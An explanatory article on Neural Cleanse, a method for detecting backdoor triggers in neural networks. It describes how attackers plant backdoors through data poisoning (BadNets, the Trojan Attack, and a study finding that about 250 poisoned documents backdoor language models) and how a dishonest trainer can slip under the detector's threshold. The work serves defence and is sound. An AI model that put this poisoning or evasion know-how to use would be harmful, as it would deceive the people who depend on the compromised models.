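# Neural Cleanse and the detection of backdoor triggers in trained neural networks

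## How backdoors get into neural networks and what a defender can check

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. For example, a backdoored model that reads traffic signs for a car might classify ordinary signs about as accurately as any comparable model, but label any sign with a small white square stuck on it as a speed limit. Testing the model on ordinary photographs would not reveal the backdoor, because those photographs do not contain the square.

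*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) proposed a way to look for such a backdoor in a trained model without knowing the trigger or seeing the training data that planted it. For each answer the model can give, the method computes the smallest pattern that produces that answer when added to any input. An unusually small pattern counts as evidence of a backdoor. How backdoors get into models explains why a defender would work with so little information.

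The sign reader is a classifier, a function that takes an input (here, the pixel values of an image) and returns a probability for each class in a fixed list. Its answer is the class with the highest probability. It computes these probabilities using layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by adjustable weights, adds the results, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. A training algorithm sets the weights by running the network on images whose correct classes are known, using a loss function to measure how wrong the network's answers are, and changing the weights step by step to reduce the loss.

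Training a large network can take weeks on many processors, so people avoid doing it themselves where they can. Some pay an outside service to do it, and others download someone else's trained model and fine-tune it, which means training it briefly on their own data. In both cases, someone outside the user's control has had control of the weights.

### Planting a backdoor

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, worked out what a dishonest trainer can do with that control. The customer usually specifies the architecture, so the attacker can't simply add a second network that detects the trigger and a final layer that overrides the normal answer when the trigger appears. The attacker has to get the same effect from the weights alone.

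Gu and colleagues created the backdoor by data poisoning, which means tampering with the training data. The attacker picks a trigger and a target class, the class that triggered inputs should receive. The attacker then copies a share of the training images, stamps the trigger on the copies, labels them with the target class, and trains on the mixture in the usual way. The training algorithm doesn't have to change, although Gu and colleagues sometimes had to adjust settings such as the step size. Because the trigger predicts the target class in the stamped images, the network lowers its loss by learning to assign triggered inputs to that class.

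Gu and colleagues first tested backdoors on handwritten digits, using a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. They trained 90 networks, one for each way of turning one digit into another. Error on ordinary images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for a network without a backdoor, and the networks failed to output the attacker's chosen digit on at most 0.09% of images with the trigger. They then tested a detector for US traffic signs with three classes (stop, speed limit, warning), using triggers about the size of a Post-it note. With a yellow square as the trigger, the network classified 90.3% of altered stop signs as speed limits. Pictures of a bomb and a flower worked slightly more often. Gu and colleagues also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it note on it, and the network classified it as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

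Fine-tuning did not remove the backdoor from an infected network trained on US traffic signs. After its last layers were retrained on clean Swedish signs, the network correctly classified 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs but only 61.6% of those with the trigger. The backdoor's effect was much weaker than in the original network, but it persisted even though the fine-tuning used no poisoned images.

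A year later, Liu, Ma and colleagues described an attack in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* that doesn't need the original training data. The attacker downloads a published model, alters it and republishes it. Briefly retraining the model to respond to an arbitrary logo worked badly when the researchers tried it, because such a logo has a small and fairly even effect on most neurons, and amplifying that effect disrupts the model's normal behaviour.

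To fit the trigger to the model, the attacker fixes only the trigger's shape and position, finds an internal neuron that the pixels in that area can strongly influence, and tunes the pixels until the neuron responds as strongly as possible. In one worked example, the neuron's value rises from 0.1 to 10. The attacker lacks the training data, so they take an average face and tune it until the model confidently assigns it to one class, then repeat this for every class. Retraining the later layers on these synthetic images, with and without the trigger, links the neuron to the target class and leaves the model's other answers roughly unchanged. The procedure takes minutes to hours. Across five applications, including face and speech recognition, it added 2.35% to the test error on average.

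The two attacks leave different traces. A BadNets attacker can choose any pattern as the trigger, and the network learns it from examples. In the Trojan Attack, the network's existing neurons largely determine what the trigger looks like.

### How exposed current models are

In the BadNets experiments on digits, the attack succeeded when stamped images made up 10% of the training set, and Wang and colleagues used 10% to 20% when they rebuilt the attack. A corrupt training service could realistically poison that much of the data, but an outsider trying to slip text into a web-scraped collection could not. Even 0.1%, the share assumed in earlier work on language models, would be 260 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in a training set of 260 billion.

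*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) suggests that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained language models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using proportionally more text for larger models. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary prose, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. They wanted a model that writes gibberish after the trigger phrase and behaves normally otherwise.

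The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest and the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens. The researchers measured success by perplexity, roughly how improbable each token of the output is. An increase of 50 already means visibly degraded text, and the poisoned models ended training with increases above 200. When the researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, the number of poisoned examples also determined whether the attack worked, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

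One person could write 250 documents, but making a model output gibberish is a modest goal for an attacker. Souly and colleagues did not test whether this backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor, which switches the output from English to German. In its own account of the study, Anthropic leaves open whether the pattern holds for larger models or more damaging behaviour, and argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen document into the training set.

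The Trojan Attack's method of altering a published model and republishing it has also become more plausible, because so many people now get models from someone other than the original developer. Hugging Face is the main platform for sharing open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) analyzed its download history up to August 2025. Three groups that mainly convert other developers' models into more convenient formats, for instance by storing the weights at lower precision, accounted for over 22% of recent downloads.

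Counts of modified models are large but imprecise. The Chinese company Alibaba said that Qwen, its family of open-weight models, had more than 300,000 derivatives (Fortune, 2026). An August 2026 Hugging Face report, quoted by Constellation Research, put the figure at 151,448, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day. The gap may be due to different definitions. In March, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives under one definition and over 200,000 when it included every model tagged Qwen.

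These numbers don't count backdoors, and presumably nearly all the people who repackage models are honest. But it is now common to get a model from a stranger who has edited someone else's weights, a situation Liu and colleagues had to ask their readers to imagine in 2018.

### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

The usual way to check a model from outside is to run it on test inputs with known correct classes and count the errors. In Gu and colleagues' formulation, the user accepts the model if its accuracy on her own test set reaches some threshold a*. The attacker must therefore keep clean accuracy, the share of ordinary inputs that the model classifies correctly, at or above a*. The attacker also wants the highest possible attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class, but the user's test does not measure this rate.

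Wang and colleagues recreated the BadNets attack on four image tasks. The trigger was a white square covering about 1% of the image or slightly more. They also trained a clean model for each task for comparison.

| Task | Classes | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy, infected model | Clean accuracy, clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10 | 99.90% | 98.54% | 98.88% |
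| German traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43 | 97.40% | 96.51% | 96.83% |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 1,283 | 97.20% | 97.50% | 98.14% |
| Faces (PubFig) | 65 | 97.03% | 95.69% | 98.31% |

The attack success rate is above 97% in every case, and the largest loss of clean accuracy is 2.62 points, for the PubFig model. A user who receives only that model measures 95.69% accuracy and, without the last column, has no particular reason to think that an honest trainer would have reached 98.31%.

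A backdoor can reduce accuracy on one class much more than the average shows. In the BadNets traffic-sign network with the bomb trigger, average clean accuracy fell from 90.0% to 87.1%, but accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A user who checked each class might have become suspicious. Liu and colleagues had suggested a similar check, which looks at whether a model's ordinary mistakes lean towards one class. When Wang and colleagues tried it, it consistently missed the backdoor in one of their models, the traffic-sign classifier.

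A defender is also unlikely to find the trigger by guessing, though they could try simple ones such as white squares. A colour patch of 4 by 4 pixels holds 48 values with 256 levels each, which allows more than 10^115 different patches in a single position, and the attacker can use a patch of another size.

### What the defender has to work with

Wang and colleagues assume a defender who has the trained model, including its weights, a set of correctly labeled clean inputs, and enough computing power to run and modify the model. She has no poisoned images and no clean version of the model to compare it with. She does not know whether the model has a backdoor. If it does, she wants to learn which class it targets, what the trigger looks like and how to disable it.

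A defender who has the model's weights can calculate how a small change to any pixel would shift its output. She can then search systematically for a trigger that she would not find by guessing.

Neural Cleanse also assumes that the backdoor sends inputs of any class to the target class, and that most classes in the model are uninfected. It makes the second assumption because each additional backdoor raises the risk of discovery. This is a guess about how attackers behave, and an attacker could still choose to infect most classes.

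Some other defences inspect the training data. Activation clustering, for example, passes all the training images of one class through the network and checks whether the internal responses split into two groups, as they tend to when some of the images carry a trigger. The defender therefore needs the original training data, which a dishonest trainer will not hand over and even honest developers increasingly keep private. Longpre and colleagues found that models with openly available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Other defences monitor a model in use for inputs that contain a trigger, so they can act only once an attacker has started using the backdoor. A defender can run Neural Cleanse earlier, after receiving a model and before putting it to use.

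### Triggers and adversarial inputs

Clean networks also fail on inputs built to fool them, so a misread stop sign does not prove that anyone tampered with the model. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network misclassifies it despite classifying the original correctly. The attacker computes the alteration without changing the network's weights.

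Wang and colleagues distinguish backdoors from adversarial examples in two ways. A backdoor trigger works on arbitrary images, while the alteration in an adversarial example is made for one image and does nothing on others. An attacker also has to put a backdoor into the model, but can make an adversarial example without access to the model during training.

Reach does not cleanly separate backdoor triggers from adversarial perturbations. A universal adversarial perturbation is a single alteration that causes misclassification when added to many different images, the same property that makes triggers dangerous. Gu and colleagues note that such perturbations can even carry over from one network architecture to another. The two still differ in origin, since Gu and colleagues describe adversarial inputs as bugs in non-malicious models, while an attacker introduces a backdoor. They also expected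 backdoors to remain a threat even if adversarial inputs were fixed, because neural networks are supposed to recognise particular features and treat them specially.

A defender may find one small pattern that makes a model put every image into the same class, but the weights don't record who, if anyone, put it there. Small printed patches can also misdirect clean networks, which makes the two cases even harder to tell apart. Wang and colleagues use size to separate them, since a planted trigger should be much smaller than any pattern that would send every image to an uninfected class.

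## Searching for the smallest trigger for each class

A backdoor creates what Wang and colleagues call a shortcut into the target class. They illustrate it with a model whose inputs lie along a line, with class B between classes A and C. In a clean model, inputs from C must move all the way past B to reach A. A backdoor for A adds a second dimension, which measures how strongly the trigger is present. The model assigns any input far enough along that dimension to A, regardless of its position on the original line, so inputs from B and C need to move only a short distance.

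### The shortcut argument

Two observations state the argument more exactly. Let T be a trigger that sends inputs to the target class t, and let |T| be its size. Let δ(t) be the size of the smallest single change that makes the model assign every input to t. Observation 1 is that

δ(t) ≤ |T|

Observation 2 adds that the trigger is much smaller than the change needed for any uninfected class i:

δ(t) ≤ |T| ≪ δ(i) for every i other than t

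If both hold, a defender can find the target class by estimating δ for every class and looking for an abnormally low value.

Observation 1 follows without an experiment, because the trigger is itself a change that sends every input to t, so the smallest such change can't be larger than the trigger. This assumes that the backdoor works on every input. The bound isn't guaranteed if the attacker restricts the backdoor to inputs from certain classes, or if the trigger sometimes fails. In four of the six infected models that Wang and colleagues tested, the planted trigger had an attack success rate between 97.03% and 97.60% on test images, while their search looks for a pattern that works on more than 99% of the images it uses. A pattern that meets this stricter standard could be larger than the planted trigger, although it wasn't in any of the six models.

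Observation 2 is an empirical claim about trained networks, because the definition of a backdoor doesn't rule out an uninfected class having a small pattern of its own. Wang and colleagues expect attackers to keep triggers small to avoid notice, and uninfected classes to need larger changes when their inputs look more distinct from one another. In all six infected models, they found that the target class had the smallest recovered trigger. The search that recovers these triggers can miss the true minimum, so the strength of this evidence depends on how the search works.

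### What the search minimises

To search through possible triggers, a defender has to describe them with numbers that she can adjust. Wang and colleagues use two sets of numbers, which they call the mask and the pattern. The pattern, Δ, is a full image of colours with the same dimensions as the input. The mask, m, has one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel position, which sets how far the pattern's colour replaces the image's own. For the pixel in row i and column j, and for colour channel c, the altered image x′ is

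x′(i, j, c) = (1 − m(i, j)) · x(i, j, c) + m(i, j) · Δ(i, j, c)

where x is the original image. A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel alone and a value of 1 replaces it completely. All the colour channels of a pixel share one mask value, and every image gets the same mask and pattern.

A pixel in a photograph of a traffic sign might have red at 40, green at 90 and blue at 200 on a scale from 0 to 255. If the pattern is yellow at that position (255, 255, 0) and the mask value is 0.25, the pixel moves a quarter of the way to yellow. The new red value is 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 255 = 93.75. Green becomes 131.25 and blue becomes 150.

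The earlier attacks used only mask values of 0 and 1, since a sticker either covers a spot or doesn't. Wang and colleagues allow fractions because their search has to calculate how a tiny change in each value would affect the model's output, which is impossible if the values can only be 0 or 1. In the example, raising the mask value from 0.25 to 0.26 raises red by 0.01 × (255 − 40) = 2.15, and the defender can calculate whether that moves the model's output towards the class she is examining.

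The search then looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

ℓ(y_t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

over the clean images in a set X. Here y_t is the candidate class and f(x′) is the list of probabilities that the model returns for the altered image. The first term, ℓ, is the cross-entropy, which for one image is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the candidate class. It is about 4.6 when the model gives that class a probability of 1%, and about 0.01 when the probability is 99%. Lowering it therefore pushes the altered images into the candidate class.

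The second term keeps the trigger small. |m| is the L1 norm of the mask, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. No entry is negative, so this is just their sum, and for a fully opaque patch it equals the number of pixels covered. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much one unit of mask counts relative to one unit of cross-entropy.

The search penalizes the L1 norm of the mask, which falls by 0.01 whether a value drops from 0.25 to 0.24 or from 0.90 to 0.89. Counting the pixels with a non-zero mask value would be a more natural measure of a trigger's size, but the count doesn't change with either drop, so it provides no gradient to guide the search. A penalty on squared values would penalize small entries very little, which would encourage a faint trigger spread over the whole image. The L1 norm penalizes each unit of mask equally, so it favours a trigger concentrated on a few pixels.

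The norm measures only the mask, so the pattern's colours don't affect it. Replacing a white pixel with a slightly greyer one adds as much to the norm as replacing it with a black one.

### Running the search

The search adjusts only the mask and pattern and keeps the model's weights fixed. It adjusts 784 mask values and 784 pattern values for a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, and just over 200,000 values in total for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

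The search uses gradient descent. It calculates the gradient, which is how quickly the objective would rise as each number increases, and then moves each number in the direction that lowers the objective. Wang and colleagues set the size of these moves with the algorithm Kingma and Ba introduced in *Adam* (2014). Adam keeps two running averages for each number, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares (*Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey*, 2025). The first average smooths out the noise that comes from using a few images at a time. Adam divides it by the square root of the second, so numbers with consistently large gradients don't move much further at each step than numbers with small ones. This suits a search over pixels, because a background pixel and a pixel in the middle of a face can affect the model's output by very different amounts.

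Choosing λ in advance is difficult because the mask spreads over much of the image if λ is too low, and shrinks until the network puts the images back in their own classes if λ is too high. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search to keep more than 99% of the images in the candidate class, and they report that the exact threshold makes little difference to detection.

Their released code shows how the adjustment works. Wang (2018), in *visualizer.py*, starts with λ at 0, so that the search first finds any pattern that works, however large, and only then begins to shrink it. The code keeps mask values between 0 and 1 by adjusting unbounded numbers and passing them through tanh, an S-shaped function, rescaled to that range. With the code's default settings, the full procedure runs as follows:

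1. Pick a class that the search has not yet covered and treat it as the candidate. Reset the mask, the pattern and Adam's running averages, and set λ to 0.
2. Adjust the mask and pattern on batches of clean images until at least 99% of the images land in the candidate class for 10 rounds in a row.
3. Set λ to a chosen starting value and keep adjusting the mask and pattern. Multiply λ by 1.5 after 10 consecutive rounds at or above 99%, and divide it by about 1.84 after 10 consecutive rounds below.
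4. Whenever a round reaches 99% with a smaller mask norm than any earlier round, save that mask and its pattern.
5. Stop once λ has moved both up and down and the best norm has improved by no more than 1% in each of 20 successive rounds, or when the search reaches its limit on rounds.
6. Go back to step 1 until every class has a recovered trigger, then compare their norms with an outlier test.

The images can come from the training set or from elsewhere. Wang and colleagues used training images, which a defender often won't have, in their main experiments. When they repeated the detection with half of the test images, they reached the same verdict on every model, infected or clean.

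Because λ keeps the success rate above 99%, the success rate doesn't indicate which class has a backdoor. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) reports that in a test on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, Neural Cleanse found patterns with success rates above 99% for infected and clean classes alike, with differences of less than one percentage point. This follows from the design, which relies on mask size to distinguish the classes, though *CLIP-Inspector* counts it against the method. In the same test, the mask norm for the infected class ranged from about 575 to 4,900, depending on the attack, and was at least 13,000 lower than for the clean classes.

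### Why the result is an upper bound

If a recovered trigger meets the 99% threshold, a mask of its size is enough, but a smaller one might also work. The objective is non-convex, which means it can have many local minima, and gradient descent can settle in one that isn't the lowest.

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *TABOR*, point out that the search will return some solution for every class, even in a clean model. In an infected model, the solution for the target class may hardly overlap with the planted trigger. If no round reaches 99%, the search has failed, but the code still saves whatever mask it has at the end, so a defender who looks only at the norms could miss the failure.

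*Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (Tao, Shen and colleagues, 2022) traces part of the difficulty to multiplying the mask by the pattern. The current value of either one can make the other look unimportant. For the yellow pixel, if the pattern's red value were 40, the same as the image's, changing the mask would have no effect on red. If the mask value were 0.01, raising the pattern's red by one unit would raise the image's red by only 0.01.

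Tao and colleagues ran the Neural Cleanse search 10 times on a clean model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, to find a pattern that makes the model classify planes as dogs. Many of the mask values fell between 0 and 0.1, so the search still produced faint changes across many pixels, which the L1 norm should discourage. One recovered trigger altered 725 of the image's 1,024 pixels and worked on 66% of test images. The researchers then set its smallest mask values to zero, a few at a time, and the success rate began to drop quickly at around 150 pixels. Their own search, which uses no mask, found a 39-pixel trigger that worked on 83% of the images.

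The gap was wider on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Neural Cleanse altered about 27,000 pixels to make a clean model classify loggerhead turtles as kangaroos, and it succeeded on 28% of unseen images. The other search altered 822 pixels and succeeded on 70%.

These comparisons exaggerate Neural Cleanse's error as judged by its own measure of size, the L1 norm. Tao and colleagues count every altered pixel as one, but a pixel with a mask value of 0.05 adds only 0.05 to that norm. Their ImageNet searches also used just 50 images from a single source class, while Wang and colleagues searched with a whole training set. Using so few images makes it harder to find a pattern that works on new ones. Still, the results show that patterns much smaller than the ones Neural Cleanse returns can exist, including in models with no planted backdoor.

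This matters for Observation 2, which compares true minimum sizes, because the defender has only estimates, each too high by an unknown amount. If the search overestimates every class by a similar proportion, the target class still stands out. If it overestimates the target class more, it can hide the backdoor, and if it overestimates uninfected classes more, the backdoor looks more unusual than it is. The only way to find out what happens in practice is to run the search on models known to be infected.

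### Planted and recovered triggers

Wang and colleagues searched for the smallest trigger for each class in six infected models, including their four BadNets models. The MNIST model has four layers and takes greyscale images. The GTSRB model has eight layers and was trained on about 35,000 colour images. The YouTube Face model also has eight layers and was trained on about 376,000 images.

PubFig has larger images but only 5,850 for training, too few to train a deep network from scratch. Wang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the last four layers of a 16-layer network already trained on faces.

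The other two models, Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark, came from the researchers who devised the Trojan Attack. Both started as the same 16-layer network, trained on 2.6 million images to recognise 2,622 people. The planted triggers cover about 7% of the image. One is a square in the bottom right corner and the other combines text with a symbol, like a watermark. The attack success rates are 99.9% and 97.6%, but the attack lowered clean accuracy from 77.2% in the original network to 70.8% and 71.4%.

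In the MNIST model, the planted trigger is an opaque white square of 4 by 4 pixels, so its mask norm is 16. The recovered trigger has a norm of 12.00 and sits in the same corner with several pixels missing. Although the attacker trained the network on the whole square, the network also responds to part of it, so the search can drop pixels. Reducing the norm from 16 to 12 lowers the penalty by 4λ, so the smaller trigger has a lower objective value as long as the average cross-entropy rises by less than 4λ.

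The table compares the planted and recovered triggers in all six models. Its last column shows to what extent the two triggers activate the same neurons.

| Model | Image size (pixels) | Planted mask norm | Recovered mask norm | Recovered as share of planted | Neuron overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28 | 16 | 12.00 | 75% | 0.807 |
| GTSRB | 32 × 32 | 16 | 14.71 | 92% | 0.892 |
| YouTube Face | 55 × 47 | 25 | 22.79 | 91% | 0.583 |
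| PubFig | 224 × 224 | 576 | 171.11 | 30% | 0.775 |
| Trojan Square | 224 × 224 | 3,481 | 311.24 | 9% | 0.104 |
| Trojan Watermark | 224 × 224 | 3,598 | 574.24 | 16% | 0.117 |

Every recovered trigger is smaller than the planted one and has an attack success rate above 97.5%. In the four BadNets models, the recovered trigger also appears in the right place. In the models that take colour images, however, it contains many non-white pixels, although the planted trigger is a white square. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network may not learn the trigger's exact shape and colour, so the pattern that activates the backdoor most effectively can differ slightly from the one the attacker used.

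In the two Trojan models, the recovered trigger looks different from the planted one and appears in a different part of the image. Wang and colleagues describe both recovered triggers as at least an order of magnitude smaller than the originals, but their figures support this only for Trojan Square, where the planted trigger is about 11 times as large. For Trojan Watermark, it is about 6 times as large.

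To find out whether two triggers that look so different use the same backdoor, Wang and colleagues examined the second-to-last layer of each network. They ranked its neurons by how much more strongly they responded to triggered images than to clean ones. The attack still worked after they set the output of all but the top 1% of the layer's neurons to zero, so those neurons were enough to activate the backdoor.

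They then measured how strongly the recovered trigger activated these neurons, using 1,000 randomly selected images. In the GTSRB model, the average activation was 42.86 on clean images, 270.11 with the recovered trigger and 304.05 with the planted one. In Trojan Square, it was 2.14 on clean images, 8.10 with the recovered trigger and 17.11 with the planted one, so the recovered trigger activated the neurons only about half as strongly as the planted one.

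The overlap figures in the table come from a second measurement. Wang and colleagues found the top 1% of neurons separately for each trigger, then divided the number of neurons that appear in both groups by the number that appear in at least one. Identical groups would score 1. If the groups are the same size, they share about 94% of their neurons for GTSRB, which scored 0.892, and about 19% for Trojan Square, which scored 0.104. The YouTube Face score is less informative than the others because the layer has only 160 neurons, so the top 1% is fewer than two.

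Wang and colleagues think the difference arises because the Trojan Attack, which retrains the network around particular neurons, can't avoid affecting others. As a result, a wider range of patterns can set off the backdoor, and the search returns the smallest one it finds, which may activate mostly different neurons from the attacker's trigger.

The PubFig model helps test this explanation because it has the same depth and image size as the Trojan models but a BadNets backdoor. Its recovered trigger is only 30% as large as the planted one, so a trigger can shrink considerably without the Trojan Attack. Yet the recovered trigger is in the right place, and its neuron overlap is 0.775. The change of place and low overlap in the Trojan models are therefore better evidence than size alone that the Trojan Attack leaves a different kind of backdoor. This evidence is still limited, because there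 are only two Trojan models and both were built from the same original network.

A recovered trigger can differ from the planted one without hindering detection, as long as it is small. The difference matters more to a defender who wants to know what the attacker's trigger looks like. In the Trojan models, the search would identify the right class but mislead her about the trigger's appearance.

A white square is about the simplest trigger an attacker could choose, so Wang and colleagues also tested a harder one, a square in which each pixel had a random colour. They planted it in the MNIST, GTSRB, YouTube Face and PubFig models, and Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor in all four. It also detected triangular and checkerboard triggers in GTSRB.

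The noisy square is probably an easier test than it sounds. Irregular colours give the search more pattern values to get right, but the objective has no penalty for colour, so a noisy square is penalised no more than a white one of the same size. The test shows that the search can handle irregular colours in a small, fixed patch. A trigger spread thinly across the whole image would be a problem for the L1 norm itself, and later search methods had to address that.

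### What the search costs

The search runs once for every class, so its running time grows with the number of classes. On one Nvidia Titan X graphics processor, Wang and colleagues needed an average of 14.6 seconds per class for the YouTube Face model, or 5.2 hours for all 1,283 classes. For larger models such as the two Trojan ones, they put the time for a full search at up to 17 days, or roughly nine minutes for each of the 2,622 classes. Splitting the classes between several processors shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

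Neural Cleanse describes a way to reduce the computation. The search finds an approximate trigger within the first few rounds, and most of the remaining rounds only refine it. A defender can therefore run a short search on every class and the full search only on classes whose triggers already look small. Wang's code has a setting for the short search that applies the size penalty from the first round, by giving λ its nonzero starting value immediately instead of beginning at 0.

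Wang and colleagues tested this on YouTube Face. After each round, they ranked all classes by mask norm and compared the 100 smallest with the previous round's 100. After the first 10 rounds, about 80 of the 100 classes stayed the same from one round to the next, and most of the changes were near the bottom of the list. They stopped the short search once more than 50 classes had carried over for 10 rounds in a row. Then they ran the full search on the top 100 classes and on another 100 chosen at random, because the outlier test requires an estimate of how large triggers for ordinary classes usually are.

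The short search took 35 minutes and the full searches took another 44, for a total of 1.3 hours, a quarter of the original time. The scheme still identified the target class, with an outlier test score of 3.92, compared with 3.91 for the original search.

The shortcut depends on the target class reaching the top 100 before the short search ends. In YouTube Face, its rank settled after roughly 12 rounds, close to when the short search stopped, so the margin was small. Wang and colleagues also used the scheme on the two Trojan models and found the target class in both. The short search could miss a backdoor whose trigger takes longer to shrink, and the full search would then never examine it.

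*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) concludes that trigger inversion often needs substantial computing resources and careful tuning before it converges on a meaningful pattern, which makes it harder to use on a large scale. It is the closing report of TrojAI, a research programme on detecting and removing backdoors that the US agency IARPA began in 2019.

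## Deciding whether one trigger is abnormally small

The search gives the defender a mask norm for each class, which serves as the size of that class's trigger. She can't judge a size on its own, since the target class's trigger ranged from 12 in the MNIST model to 574 in Trojan Watermark. She therefore compares the classes within one model, and she needs a rule for how much smaller than the others a trigger must be before she calls its class infected.

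### The anomaly index

Wang and colleagues base their rule on the median absolute deviation, or MAD. The defender finds the median size, which is the middle value when she puts the sizes in order, or the midpoint of the two middle values if their number is even. She then works out how far each size lies from the median, ignoring the sign, and takes the median of those distances. That is the MAD. The anomaly index of a class is

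index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The defender flags a class as infected if its trigger has an anomaly index above 2 and is smaller than the median. A trigger much larger than the median also has a high index, but this only means that the class is hard to reach, so the rule ignores it. The defender considers the model infected if at least one class is flagged.

Suppose an invented model has ten classes, whose recovered triggers have sizes 12, 70, 75, 80, 82, 85, 90, 95, 100 and 110. The median is 83.5. The distances from it, in increasing order, are 1.5, 1.5, 3.5, 6.5, 8.5, 11.5, 13.5, 16.5, 26.5 and 71.5, so the MAD is 10. The smallest trigger is 71.5 below the median, which gives its class an index of 71.5 / (1.4826 × 10) = 4.82. No other class has an index as high as 2. In this model, the rule flags any class whose trigger is smaller than 83.5 − 2 × 14.826, or about 53.8.

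The constant 1.4826 converts the MAD into an estimate of the standard deviation. In a normal distribution (the bell curve), half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the mean, so the MAD equals 0.6745 standard deviations, and 1 / 0.6745 is 1.4826. If the sizes follow a normal distribution, an index of 2 means roughly two standard deviations from the centre.

The mean and standard deviation would work badly here because the outlier distorts both. The nine clean classes in the example have a mean of 87.4 and a standard deviation of 12.7. Adding the infected class lowers the mean to 79.9 and raises the standard deviation to 26.7, which puts the infected class only 2.5 standard deviations below the mean. A more extreme outlier could increase that distance only slightly, because no value in a set of ten can lie more than 2.85 standard deviations from the mean. The median and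 MAD each depend only on the middle of an ordered list, so neither would change if the smallest trigger had size 1 instead of 12, and the index would rise to 5.56.

The index has an upper limit for small triggers, because a trigger's size can't be negative and so can't be further below the median than zero is. If the clean classes' trigger sizes vary so much that 2 × 1.4826 × MAD exceeds the median, the rule can't flag any class, however small its trigger.

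### Results on the six models

In all six infected models, the class with the smallest trigger had an anomaly index above 3, while the highest index in every matching clean model was below 2. These results separate the two groups, but the sample is small. The two Trojan models started from the same network, so there were only five different clean models. A test that wrongly flags 45% of clean models would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of the five.

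The rule also flagged some clean classes. In MNIST, GTSRB, PubFig and Trojan Watermark, it flagged only the target class. In YouTube Face it flagged the target class and 23 clean ones, and in Trojan Square it flagged one clean class. When Wang and colleagues used the short search on YouTube Face, the number of wrongly flagged classes fell from 23 to 9.

Wang and colleagues don't consider these false alarms a problem in practice. The flagged classes are easier to reach than the others, which is useful for the model's user to know, and retraining the model to resist their triggers as well reduced accuracy by less than 1%. This is a fair answer if the defender plans to repair the model anyway. It is less helpful if she wants to know which person the attacker chose to impersonate, because she now has 24 candidates, although in these models the one with the smallest trigger was the correct choice.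 A wrong flag also does more harm when the whole model is clean, since the defender may reject it or accuse an honest trainer.

### Testing many classes at once

If trigger sizes followed a normal distribution, 2.3% of clean classes would fall more than two standard deviations below the mean, or about 29 classes in a model with 1,283. If the classes were also independent, even a clean model with ten classes would have a 21% chance of at least one false flag, and one with 43 classes would have a 63% chance.

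Wang and colleagues take an index above 2 to mean a probability of more than 95% that the class is an outlier, and an index above 3 to mean a probability of more than 99.7% that the model is infected. Those percentages are the shares of a normal distribution within two and three standard deviations of the mean, so they describe how rarely a single clean class would score so high. The probability that a flagged model is infected also depends on how common infected models are. Suppose that one model in 100 has a backdoor, and that the test flags all of the infected models and 21% of the clean ones. Out of 10,000 models, it would flag 100 infected and 2,079 clean ones, so less than 5% of the flagged models would have a backdoor.

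The normal distribution is only a rough guide to the number of false flags. It predicts 29 for each YouTube Face model, but the infected model had 23 and the clean one had none. For Trojan Square it predicts about 60, and there was one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that trigger sizes have an asymmetric distribution and can't fall below zero. They cite later statistical work as showing that the MAD works for asymmetric distributions, but even if it measures the spread well, the 2.3% figure applies only to a normal distribution. A model whose trigger sizes cluster tightly at the lower end, with a few very large ones, would produce fewer false flags, while a model with a group of easily reached classes would produce more. The classes also aren't independent, since their triggers all come from one network and one set of images.

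A standard correction for multiple testing is to divide the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. If trigger sizes are still assumed to be normally distributed, the threshold must rise from 2 to about 2.6 for ten classes, and to about 3.95 for the 1,283 classes in YouTube Face, to keep the chance of any false flag in a clean model at 5%. The target class in YouTube Face scored 3.91, so a defender who applied the correction would have narrowly missed the backdoor.

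The threshold of 2 is still in use. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) gives it as Neural Cleanse's rule, but also shows that a dishonest trainer can push the anomaly index below it.

### Models with few classes

A model with few classes has fewer chances of a false flag, but the defender also has fewer trigger sizes to compare. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) proved in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* that the index is useless with two classes. The median of two sizes is their midpoint, so both lie the same distance from it, and that distance is also the MAD. The index is therefore always 1 / 1.4826, or 0.67. A two-class spam filter or tumour detector would pass every time, even if its trainer had planted a backdoor.

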